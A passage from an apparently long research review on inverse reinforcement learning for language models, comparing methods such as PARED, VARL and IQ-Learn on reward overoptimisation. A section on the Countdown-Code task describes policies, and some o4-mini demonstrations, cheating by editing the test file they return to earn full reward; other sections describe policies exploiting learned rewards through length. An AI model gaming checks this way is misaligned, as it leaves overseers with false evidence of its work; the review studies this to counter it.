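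Chirra and colleagues argue that the choice of reward formula affects how stable training is, even when the formulas have the same ideal endpoint. GAIL's reward mainly encourages the policy to give underrepresented answers, log D mainly discourages overrepresented ones, and AIRL's reward does both equally. The researchers had a language model propose and recombine formulas, and kept those whose trained policies came closest to the expert's behaviour. The best formula outperformed the hand-designed ones on simulated robots and simple video games that weren't used to select it, but it has no theoretical guarantee of convergence.

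GAIL worked well on Ho and Ermon's physics tasks. On most of the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while direct imitation never exceeded 60%. Direct imitation needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target. The demonstrations came from policies that Ho and Ermon trained on the true reward, so they were much closer to optimal than a typical rater's answers would be.

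Ho and Ermon also explain that a perfect match isn't desirable in practice, because a policy that exactly matched a finite set of demonstrations would never do anything they didn't contain. A chatbot, for example, would repeat the demonstrated answers word for word. A useful discriminator must therefore ignore some differences between the policy's answers and the demonstrations, and whether this is safe depends on which ones it ignores.

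### The three-answer example with a discriminator

In the three-answer example, the reference policy gives ordinary answers (A) 89.9% of the time, good answers (B) 10% and exploiting answers (C) 0.1%. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. Suppose experts give A answers 20% of the time and B answers 80%, and never give C answers. Suppose also that A answers are short, B and C answers are long, and the discriminator's only input is whether an answer is long.

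Long answers make up 80% of the demonstrations and 10.1% of the policy's answers. The optimal discriminator gives long answers 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.101) ≈ 0.89 and short answers 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.899) ≈ 0.18. If developers refit it as the policy changes, these numbers move together:

| Share of long answers from the policy | D for long answers | D for short answers | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
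| 10.1% | 0.89 | 0.18 | Towards long |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | Towards long |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | Towards short |

With refitting, the policy settles at giving long answers 80% of the time, as the experts do. If developers instead freeze the discriminator at the start and use its log-odds as the reward, the result depends on the KL penalty. With a KL penalty at strength s = 1, the policy still gives long answers 80% of the time, because the frozen log-odds contain exactly the correction that the reference policy needs. But at s = 2 the share is over 99%, and without a KL penalty it approaches 100%.

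In this example the overshoot helps. The discriminator treats B and C answers alike, so the policy keeps giving about a hundred B answers for every C answer. The mean true reward rises from 0.78 at the experts' share of long answers to 0.97 when every answer is long. A matching method stops at the demonstrators' behaviour even when going further would be better. The overshoot would be more dangerous if the discriminator measured length in words. A frozen discriminator that had learned that longer answers look more like demonstrations might keep rewarding length far beyond anything the experts wrote.

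Refitting doesn't enable the discriminator to distinguish B from C. A policy that gives A answers 20% of the time and C answers 80% would also get a D of 0.5 for everything, although its mean true reward is −1.6. The discriminator wouldn't cause a shift to C answers, but it wouldn't correct one caused by something else, such as a second reward or C answers being easier to write. A discriminator that could distinguish all three kinds would give C answers a D of 0, because experts never write them, and the policy would learn to stop giving them. The next section covers whether policies exploit gaps like this in practice.

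### What SFT covers and reverse KL leaves out

SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ π), which averages log(p/π) over the demonstrations. If the policy almost never gives an answer that demonstrators sometimes give, log(p/π) is very large for that answer. SFT therefore makes the policy cover everything in the demonstrations, even if that puts some probability on answers nobody demonstrated. Reverse KL averages log(π/p) over the policy's own answers. It heavily penalises answers that demonstrators would almost never give, but adds only a small penalty when the policy leaves out a demonstrated answer.

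A policy flexible enough to match the demonstrators exactly would minimise both, but the choice between the two matters when the policy is less flexible. Suppose demonstrators give a brief answer 60% of the time, a detailed answer 39% and a garbled one 1%, and that a small model can learn only one of two policies. The narrow policy gives the brief answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. The broad policy gives the brief and detailed answers 35% of the time each and a garbled one 30%, because the model often garbles its answers when it tries to produce both kinds.

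| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Broad | 0.33 | 0.79 |

Forward KL favours the broad policy and reverse KL favours the narrow one. Most users would presumably prefer the narrow policy, since it rarely writes nonsense. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that researchers often recommend reverse KL for imitation because forward KL can produce dangerous behaviour. But a policy trained with reverse KL concentrates on common answers, so it may never mention a drug's rare side effect, for example, if only a minority of demonstrators do.

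### How small errors add up

The choice of divergence also helps explain compounding error. SFT trains the model to continue the demonstrator's text, but when the model answers a user, it has to continue its own. After one odd token, the text so far may be unlike any demonstration, which makes further errors more likely.

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance at each token of writing something no demonstrator would write, and otherwise imitates the demonstrators perfectly. Its forward KL is only 0.001 nats per token, or 0.5 nats for a 500-token answer. But 39% of such answers contain at least one error, and those errors can lead to more. The reverse KL is infinite, because the policy sometimes gives answers that demonstrators never give. So SFT penalises the last rare errors only weakly, while a method based on reverse KL penalises them strongly. A discriminator that takes the policy's complete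 answers as input can also penalise the errors directly.

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Mark Braverman and colleagues that measured this drift in language models. A perfect model's uncertainty about the next token should stay about the same as the text gets longer. In practice, uncertainty grew, even for models that predicted human text well one token at a time.

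Ghasemipour and colleagues compared methods that use different divergences to find out why adversarial methods do better than direct imitation on robots. They concluded that adversarial methods do better mainly because they match the situations the demonstrator gets into, not just the actions taken in each one. The direction of the KL divergence mattered less.

This explanation doesn't fully apply to language models. SFT already minimises the forward KL between distributions over whole answers. In addition, a robot that has stumbled can learn to regain its balance, but a language model normally can't delete a token it has written and can only continue sensibly from it. Training on the policy's own answers may therefore help language models less than it helps robots.

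### SFT with an extra term

Adversarial training is unstable, and generating new answers throughout training is slow. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by adapting inverse soft-Q-learning (IQ-Learn), which has no discriminator and can learn from a fixed set of demonstrations.

The method relies on the fact that a policy and its value function together determine the reward. Write s for the text so far, a for the next token and s′ for the text after adding it. The value v(s) is the total future reward expected from s, including a bonus for randomness. If π is the best policy for some reward r, then

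r(s, a) = λ × (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′)),

where λ is the size of the randomness bonus, γ is a discount on later tokens, and v is measured in units of λ. Substituting this formula for the reward in the two-player game, with another measure of difference called the χ² divergence, leaves a single loss to minimise. Apart from a constant factor in the first term, the average loss per demonstrated token is

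λ × (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γ v(s′))² − log π(a | s).

The last term is the ordinary SFT loss. The squared term is called a temporal-difference term because it compares the values at two successive steps. It requires the probability of a token to be consistent with how much it changes the prospects for the rest of the answer, so information about later tokens affects earlier choices. Setting λ to 0 gives SFT. The value function needs no extra network because it can be calculated from the scores the language model already produces for each possible next token.

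Wulfmeier and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on summarisation, translation and school mathematics, using T5 models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. They describe the improvements over SFT as small but notable, with the clearest gains in mathematics. The models' answers also became more varied. On small sets of news articles, SFT overfitted and its summaries got worse as training continued, but IQ-Learn's didn't. The gains were larger with less data and with longer answers, as one would expect if IQ-Learn reduces compounding error.

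It was also fast, taking 196 milliseconds per update on the smallest T5 model, compared with 189 for SFT and 451 for GAIL. GAIL worked on T5 only after initial training with SFT, and was very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2.

However, the basic version of IQ-Learn doesn't train on the policy's own answers. If the policy develops a bad habit that doesn't appear in the demonstrations, the method has no example of it to penalise. It therefore lacks the feature of IRL that seemed most likely to prevent overoptimisation. Adding the policy's own answers to the training data made the answers more varied but barely improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to undo its mistakes.

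They also examined the reward implied by a version that used some of the policy's own answers. In summarisation, this reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. In mathematics, its correlation with whether the final answer was correct was only 0.17. The rewards implied by SFT had correlations close to zero in both cases. A reward so weakly related to correctness would be a poor choice to freeze and optimise hard.

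### Matching a network's features

Jelassi and colleagues return to feature matching, but take the features from a neural network instead of a list. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, runs each text through a frozen copy of the language model made before training. The features φ are the copy's internal activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. For each prompt, the policy generates several continuations, and training reduces the squared distance between their average features and those of the demonstrated continuation.

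This leads to a simple reward. For a demonstrated continuation y, the reward of a sampled continuation ŷ is

2φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ) · (average φ of the policy's other samples),

where the dot means multiplying matching features and adding up the results. A sample earns more if it resembles the demonstration and less if it resembles the policy's other samples, which discourages the policy from always writing the same thing. On average over demonstrations, the reward is 2φ(ŷ) · (demonstrators' average features − policy's average features). The second factor plays the part of the opponent in Abbeel and Ng's method. It gives weight to the features in which the policy falls short, and it changes automatically as the policy does, without any training. In the three-answer example, with length as the only feature, the reward for a long answer would start at 2 × (0.8 − 0.101) ≈ 1.4 and fall to zero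 at the experts' share.

Jelassi and colleagues compared this method with SFT and with reinforcement learning on a reward that a program computes. In one experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming questions with reference solutions, with unit tests as the reward for reinforcement learning. These are the best results they report for each method when training starts from the base model:

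| Training | Correct with one answer | Correct within 16 attempts | SFT loss on held-out solutions | Feature distance from solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Energy-based fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning without using the unit tests. It also predicted held-out solutions better than SFT, although SFT trains directly for that. Reinforcement learning solved more problems than SFT but moved the policy away from the reference solutions on both measures.

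The translation results look more like overoptimisation. The reward for reinforcement learning here was BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The resulting policy scored higher than SFT on BLEU (0.176 against 0.160) but lower on COMET, a separate measure of translation quality (0.697 against 0.717). Some of its translations started well and then drifted into lists of other languages. Energy-based fine-tuning beat SFT on both BLEU (0.182) and COMET (0.725). When both methods started from an SFT model, reinforcement learning had the higher BLEU score and energy-based fine-tuning the higher COMET score.

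The policy generated only eight tokens at a time during training, so these experiments provide little evidence about the long, free-form answers where overoptimisation is usually a concern. The models also had at most 7 billion parameters. The features' contribution is unclear, because replacing the frozen network's weights with random ones made the results only slightly worse, and using a larger network didn't help. The method can match only what its features capture, just as the discriminator in the three-answer example matched only length. The experiments didn't test whether a policy could match the features while giving bad answers.

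### When learning a reward first helps

Learning a reward model has no obvious advantage over training the policy directly on the same data. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than that data, and neither can answers the policy generates itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two approaches give the same result under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards, where a policy's implied reward for an answer is the log of the probability the policy gives that answer.

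They also prove a version of this for demonstrations. Raising the log-probability of the demonstrations while lowering that of the policy's own answers resembles IRL, but on average it is equivalent to SFT. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering every answer's log-probability in proportion to how often the policy gives it cancels out exactly. Comparing demonstrations with the policy's own answers therefore doesn't help by itself, and any advantage over SFT must come from how the reward differs from the policy.

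Swamy and colleagues nevertheless found that fitting a reward model first helped in practice. They used preference comparisons to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, either directly with DPO or by fitting a reward model first. In the second case, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. Both methods used the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm. With GPT-4o as the judge, the reward model raised the win rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

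They considered several explanations and favour the one that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A simple reward can be learned from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward. Direct training has to search among all policies, including many that are not best for any simple reward. Another explanation was that extra training examples might make learning easier even if they add no information, but adding more prompts, which nearly tripled the training data, hardly changed the results.

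This explanation predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They had the models write two-word summaries, which makes writing about as simple as judging, and the advantage fell to about one percentage point at most. They also replaced the judge's preferences with a score for overlap with a particular human summary. A reward model can't predict this score well unless it has learned that summary, and a policy that had learned it could copy it. Learning a reward first gave no advantage here. In the original task, reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as larger ones, which also suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

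These tests support the explanation but don't prove it, since they cover one kind of task and use preference comparisons. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations, and cite other studies in which IRL did better than SFT. If they are right, IRL should help most when demonstrations are scarce and good answers are easier to recognise than to write. But its advantage would then depend on the reward being simple, and a simple reward can leave out something important. For example, a discriminator whose only input is length can learn from very few demonstrations that experts write long answers, but it can't distinguish B from C however many demonstrations it is trained on.

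## Does inverse reinforcement learning avoid overoptimisation in language models?

Learning a reward from demonstrations doesn't by itself prevent overoptimisation. If developers freeze the learned reward, a policy can exploit it much as it would one trained on preferences. Refitting the reward during training has prevented this in a few small experiments, but the result depended heavily on which features of an answer the discriminator could use.

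The most direct evidence comes from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, in which Michał Wiliński, Liu Leqi and Chirag Nagpal trained the same policy against a frozen reward and against a refitted one. They call their method Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED).

### A reward with eight inputs

The policy had to answer the same prompt differently for adults and for children. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of conversations that test whether a model is helpful and harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts once for each audience. The policy was Qwen2.5 Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. Wiliński and colleagues started PARED either from this model or from a copy they had first trained on the demonstrations with SFT.

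PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model rates from 1 to 10. Five are the proportions of the answer that belong to each of five topics, which a standard statistical method finds in the texts. The last is the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The discriminator is a logistic regression. It multiplies the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products by learned weights, adds up the 44 results and a constant, and applies the logistic function. The output D is the estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration, and the reward is log D. Each audience has its own discriminator. There are so few weights that developers can read them to see which features the reward favours.

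This discriminator can't tell the policy's answers from the demonstrations once each of the 44 terms has the same average in both. It therefore extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching from averages to variances and correlations. Two sets of answers could agree on all 44 averages and still differ, for example if one contained more false claims. The discriminator could detect that difference only if the false claims affected Gemma's scores.

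Training begins by fitting the discriminators to the demonstrations and the starting policy's answers. The policy then writes four answers to each prompt in a batch, the discriminators are refitted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Each refit gives equal weight to the original data and to answers from the last 30 steps, matched with demonstrations. The KL penalty has a weight of β = 0.01. The frozen version is the same except that it skips the refits.

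Wiliński and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the final policies' answers with the original Instruct model's on 400 new prompts for each audience. Gemini judged each pair in both orders. Pairs with conflicting verdicts counted as ties, which the win rates exclude.

### Freezing the reward

These are the win rates against the Instruct model. For comparison, SFT alone had a win rate of 79.0%.

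| Features | Starting model | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Instruct | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| All eight | SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | Instruct | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

With all eight features, training the SFT model on the frozen reward made it much worse. Its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged only 532. The discriminator's AUC, which is the probability that a random demonstration scores higher than a random answer from the policy, fell to 0.076. The policy's answers therefore outscored the demonstrations about 92% of the time. This is overoptimisation, because the learned score rose while the judged quality fell.

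The discriminator's weights help explain the growth in length. For adults, the weight on length was 2.57 and the weight on its square was 2.75. Ignoring the products of length with other features, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds, which would raise D from 0.5 to 0.91. This increases the reward by only 0.6, but the exact solution of the RLHF objective divides the reward by β = 0.01, so the answer's relative probability rises by a factor of e⁶⁰. With such a weak KL penalty, even a small reward for length could cause this growth.

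The results also depended on the starting model. When training began from the Instruct model, the frozen reward didn't make answers much longer. Gemini rated the refitted policy's answers above the frozen policy's in 53.4% of decided comparisons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One possible reason is that the SFT model's answers already closely resembled the demonstrations. The discriminator's initial AUC was about 0.52 for the SFT model, barely better than chance, and 0.83 for the Instruct model. A reward fitted to the SFT model's answers would then depend on slight differences between those answers and the demonstrations, which might be a poor guide once the policy had changed. If so, freezing an IRL reward may be especially risky when the policy already imitates the demonstrators well.

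### What refitting corrected

Refitting largely prevented the growth in length. Starting from the SFT model, the average answer grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the AUC stayed near 0.54. Gemini preferred the refitted policy to the frozen one in 84.2% of decided comparisons. As in the three-answer example, the reward for length presumably shrank when the policy wrote more long answers.

But removing length from the features made refitting almost unnecessary. The frozen reward then produced a win rate of 83.7% from the SFT model, against 84.6% with refitting. (Wiliński and colleagues evaluated the policies with and without length in separate batches, so small differences between the two sets of results may not mean much.) Most of the benefit of refitting in this experiment therefore came from correcting the reward for one feature, length.

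A developer who knew that length would cause trouble could have removed that feature. Refitting is more useful when developers don't know which feature the policy will exploit. However, it can't correct an exploit that the discriminator's features don't capture, as with the B and C answers in the three-answer example.

The refitted reward also didn't bring the SFT model closer to the demonstrations overall. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the policy's and demonstrations' feature distributions with MMD², a statistic that is zero when the distributions are identical. During training from the SFT model, MMD² rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, and the final answers were about 20% longer than the demonstrations. During training from the Instruct model, which started much further away, it fell from 0.0650 to 0.0199.

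Closer imitation of these features therefore doesn't explain the rise from 79.0% to 85.8%. The policy may have improved in ways the features miss, or moved towards a style or length that Gemini favours. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's preferences could account for some of the gain. They evaluated these policies only at the end of training, so the results show that refitting avoided the frozen reward's failure over 1,250 steps, but not whether answer quality had peaked earlier or would have fallen later.

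### Other uses of the same demonstrations

Of the methods tested, PARED performed best on Qwen but not on a second model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The table gives each policy's win rate against its original Instruct model.

| Training | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the evaluator's scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |
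| SFT, then PARED with refitting | 85.8% | 61.8% |

The evaluator in the third row is the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that supplies two of PARED's features. The reward was just the average of the model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. On Qwen, training on this reward gave a lower win rate than SFT alone. That looks like overoptimisation, although we can't tell from the final win rate whether the answers improved before they got worse. On Gemma, the same reward did much better than PARED.

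It is unclear why the order changed. Gemma may have had less to learn from the demonstrations, so matching them left little room for improvement, whereas maximising a score could improve it further. SFT brought Gemma's answers close to the demonstrations on the eight features, but Gemini rated those answers no better than the original model's.

DPO normally learns from preference comparisons, but this experiment had none. For each prompt, Wiliński and colleagues labelled the GPT-5.1 demonstration as preferred and a saved Qwen answer as rejected, even when training Gemma. Nobody had judged which answer was better, so DPO was in effect another way to imitate GPT-5.1, with Qwen's answers as examples of what not to write.

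This makes the comparison with DPO a poor test of RLHF. Raters in RLHF usually compare two of the model's own answers, whereas a pair made of a GPT-5.1 demonstration and a Qwen answer mainly shows how those two models differ. DPO also has no separate reward model. PARED's lead of about four percentage points over DPO on Qwen therefore doesn't show that IRL overoptimises less than RLHF. Whether PARED is the better imitation method is also uncertain, because the two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

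PARED also improved on SFT in other settings. With only 500 demonstrations, SFT had a win rate of 57.9% on Qwen, and adding PARED raised it to 65.5%. On prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback, with demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, adding PARED raised the win rate from 56.1% to 66.6%. Starting PARED directly from the Instruct model did better still on UltraFeedback, at 71.7%. But all these experiments used small policies, model-written demonstrations and a single model as judge.

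### Adding a discriminator to another reward

An IRL reward can also restrain a policy that is training on something else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a discriminator with an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. Their method is called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), and its reward is

V(y) × D(φ(y)).

V(y) is 1 if answer y passes the check and 0 if it fails. D is the output of a discriminator that is refitted during training, and φ selects or summarises the parts of the answer that the discriminator receives. The discriminator is a language model with an added classification layer. It trains on demonstrations and on the policy's answers that pass the check, because failed answers get no reward regardless of the value of D.

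Multiplying the two rewards gives correctness priority. A failing answer earns 0 and D is always positive, so every passing answer earns more than every failing one. Using the discriminator's log-odds instead of D wouldn't guarantee this, because they are negative for answers that look unlike demonstrations. A correct answer in an unusual style could then earn less than a wrong one.

Damani and colleagues first tested VARL on fixing bugs in Python programs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 22,000 buggy programs from programming competitions, using human-written fixes as demonstrations. A fix counted as correct if the program passed its unit tests. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the model's edits stayed about as small as the human ones. Reinforcement learning on the unit tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model often rewrote programs from scratch despite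 instructions not to.

A version trained only on the discriminator's output also made small edits, but it didn't improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest that demonstrations show the size of an edit clearly but its correctness only implicitly. Training on the discriminator's output could therefore make the policy's edits look human without making the policy better at finding the bug.

### Stories that win but sound alike

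The second task was writing stories, and the demonstrations were 25,000 highly rated stories from Reddit. No program can check a story's quality, so Damani and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite instead. A story passed if Gemini preferred it to a human one. This task is closer to RLHF than the bug-fixing task was, although the preferences came from a model and no reward model was fitted to human comparisons.

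A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the finished policies. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's preferences alone raised it slightly more but made the stories much less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten or excessively descriptive, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human distribution.

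These results show a loss of variety, but not clearly a loss of quality, because GPT-5.5 also preferred the less varied policy's stories. A reader might like one ominous story, and the repetition becomes obvious only after reading several. A discriminator can penalise this repetition because it compares how often the policy and people write such stories, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each story separately.

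Training only on the discriminator kept the stories diverse and human-like, but raised the win rate just slightly. Matching can therefore avoid overoptimisation without improving the answers much by itself. It is still useful if developers have another reward that improves them.

The choice of φ also mattered here. In the main experiment, the discriminator read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read complete stories, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter during training, and the policy earned less reward from Gemini. This happened even though the discriminator was refitted throughout, so refitting doesn't always solve the length problem as it did for PARED. Damani and colleagues say they reduced the instability of adversarial training but couldn't eliminate it, while Wiliński and colleagues report no instability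 with their much simpler discriminator.

### A check that the policy can cheat

The third task, Countdown-Code, is the clearest test of reward hacking. A model must combine three or four integers to reach a target. It returns a solution file and a copy of the test file, which it is supposed to leave unchanged. The reward program runs the solution against the returned copy, so the model can earn full reward by altering the tests. The gold reward uses the original test file.

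Damani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on demonstrations by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which cheated in this way. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. When the flawed check was the only reward, more than 96% of answers cheated. KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 didn't prevent this. Damani and colleagues think a cheating answer can stay close to the SFT model because it can share most of its tokens and local patterns with an honest one.

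VARL reduced cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with training on the original tests. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the policy and gave those answers less reward.

Suppose the discriminator D can see only whether an answer cheats. If 10% of demonstrations and half of the policy's passing answers cheat, the optimal D is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17 for cheating answers and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64 for honest ones, so the policy gains by cheating less. But if only about 1% of its passing answers cheat, D is about 0.9 for cheating answers and 0.48 for honest ones, and matching should then push cheating back up towards 10%.

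The observed rate of 1% is therefore lower than this explanation predicts. Perhaps the policy had become so unlikely to cheat that it rarely produced a cheating answer for training to reward. The real discriminator also took in much more of each answer than this simple one. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that VARL would stay below the demonstrations' rate of cheating if training continued.

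Multiplying the check by the discriminator's output seems to have been important on this task. When Damani and colleagues added the two instead, a cheating answer still received positive reward even though the discriminator had detected it. Multiplying them reduced that reward almost to zero. The choice made little difference on bug fixing.

The policy in this experiment exploited a program rather than a preference model. Tampering with a test file is a specific act that is visible in the text the discriminator reads, and 90% of the demonstrations contained no tampering. A preference model might overrate a slightly too confident tone or a plausible false claim. These would be harder for a discriminator to recognise, especially if the demonstrations contained them too. VARL shows that IRL can reduce exploitation of another reward, but it doesn't show how well this would work in ordinary RLHF.

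### Learning who wrote the answer

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) warn in *InverseRLignment* that when a different model or a person writes the demonstrations, the discriminator may learn to recognise them by that writer's choice of verbs or formatting. These habits may be the easiest way to identify a demonstration, and the policy can then raise its reward by copying them without giving better answers.

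Using PARED's eight features, Wiliński and colleagues' discriminators distinguished GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.875. In a control experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and one with neutral instructions, and the AUC fell to 0.676. Much of the original difference therefore seems to have come from which model wrote the answers, even though the features excluded most details of wording.

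A discriminator that recognises authors well may be less useful for choosing between answers by the same author. When PARED's reward selected the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini picked the selected answer over a random alternative in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the limited variety among the 16 answers.

As a remedy, Sun and van der Schaar first train the policy on the demonstrations with SFT, then train a discriminator to score the SFT model's answers above those of the original model. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same model, so they have fewer irrelevant differences, and the discriminator should mainly learn to recognise what the SFT model learned from the demonstrations. They then freeze the discriminator and use it to choose among the SFT model's answers with best-of-N, which avoids adversarial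 training.

This assumes that SFT mostly improved the model. If SFT also taught it to repeat itself, as seems to have happened in Damani and colleagues' story experiment, the discriminator could learn to reward repetition. Selecting for a high score would then make the repetition worse.

Sun and van der Schaar tested the remedy on two tasks from HH-RLHF, with demonstrations written by GPT-4. They trained GPT-2 to be harmless and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be helpful. Of three ways to build a discriminator from the same data, comparing the SFT model with the original model gave the highest gold scores. On the harmlessness task, the demonstrations had an average gold score of 1.70 and the SFT model 1.79. Selecting one of N answers from the SFT model raised its score to 2.17 at N = 10 and 2.33 at N = 50.

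The selected answers thus scored higher than the demonstrations, with no sign of a decline. But best-of-50 corresponds to only about 2.9 nats of KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' experiments show that optimising a reward can keep improving answers well beyond that point and then make them worse.

### Comparisons with preference-trained rewards

To test whether IRL overoptimises less than RLHF, researchers would need to train the same starting policy on both kinds of reward and plot the gold score against the KL divergence for each. A fair test would also include a preference model refitted on fresh comparisons, because Wolf and colleagues found that these delay overoptimisation in RLHF too. Neither the PARED nor the VARL experiments provide such a test, since they include no reward model trained on human preferences.

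Sun and van der Schaar come closer to answering this question. They also trained a reward model on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF, and measured the gold scores of the answers each reward chose in best-of-N sampling as N increased. Their IRL reward did as well as or better than the preference-trained one. They then had GPT-4 compare the two rewards' answers at a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the SFT model, a distance that best-of-N normally needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach.

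| GPT-4's verdict | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer chosen by the IRL reward is better | 42% | 32% |
| Answer chosen by the preference-trained reward is better | 23% | 38% |
| Tie | 35% | 30% |

Neither reward had collapsed at this point. GPT-4 rated the answers chosen using each reward above the SFT model's own answers more often than not on both tasks, and more than 90% of the time on helpfulness. The IRL reward did better on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness, so neither reward was consistently better.

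This is encouraging for IRL, because its reward needed no human comparisons. However, the discriminator was frozen, so the experiment can't show whether refitting gives IRL an advantage. The experiment also used only best-of-N, which is probably a milder test than reinforcement learning because it selects from answers that the SFT model already writes. The verdicts at 10 nats cover only one amount of optimisation, so they don't show whether either reward had passed its peak.

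Other work has trained policies with IRL but tested different things. RARO, a 2025 method by Locke Cai and colleagues, uses expert answers to train a policy to reason, without a program to check the results. Its critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question, and both the policy and the critic keep learning. Damani and colleagues describe its performance as strong, which supports adversarial imitation as a way to teach reasoning but doesn't show whether further training would make the answers worse.

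In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the maximum likelihood form of IRL, alternating between updating the policy and refitting the reward model on demonstrations. They applied it to a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on general conversation.

They report better results than SFT and than SPIN, a method that repeatedly applies DPO with demonstrations as the preferred answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. Their learned reward could also predict preferences in data it hadn't been trained on. They emphasise comparisons with other methods that use only demonstrations, and these comparisons don't show whether IRL withstands more optimisation than RLHF.

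Zeng and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that comes from having a limited number of demonstrations. If every reward lies between 0 and C, and the reference policy gives every answer a log-probability of at least −L, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in their objective is at most

(C + L) × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of demonstrations. Even with 10,000 demonstrations, C = 10 and L = 400, this allows an error of about 5.6 nats at 95% confidence. The formula also has no term for how many different rewards the training could choose from, so it appears to apply only to a reward chosen before seeing the demonstrations. Training chooses the reward that fits those demonstrations best, which could make its estimated performance too optimistic. The objective itself measures how probable the demonstrations are under the policy, so even an exact estimate would not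 guarantee that the policy's answers were good.

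## What changes when human raters write the demonstrations?

A method that perfectly matches its demonstrations reproduces the demonstrators' mistakes along with their good answers. This does little harm if the demonstrators are experts. If they are raters of ordinary skill, the method may do better or worse than RLHF, depending on how often the raters make mistakes and how hard the developers would otherwise have optimised a reward learned from preferences.

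### The three-answer example with raters

In the three-answer example, experts gave ordinary answers (A) 20% of the time and good answers (B) 80% of the time, so a policy that matched them had a mean true reward of 0.80. Suppose raters write the demonstrations instead, and 60% of their answers are ordinary, 35% are good and 5% are exploiting answers (C), which are confident, well written and false. A policy that matches the raters perfectly then has a mean true reward of 0.35 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.25.

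| Training | Mean true reward |
|---|---|
| None (the reference policy) | 0.10 |
| Matching the experts | 0.80 |
| Matching the raters | 0.25 |
| Moderate optimisation of the proxy reward (s = 2) | 0.37 |
| Strong optimisation of the proxy reward (s = 4) | −0.05 |

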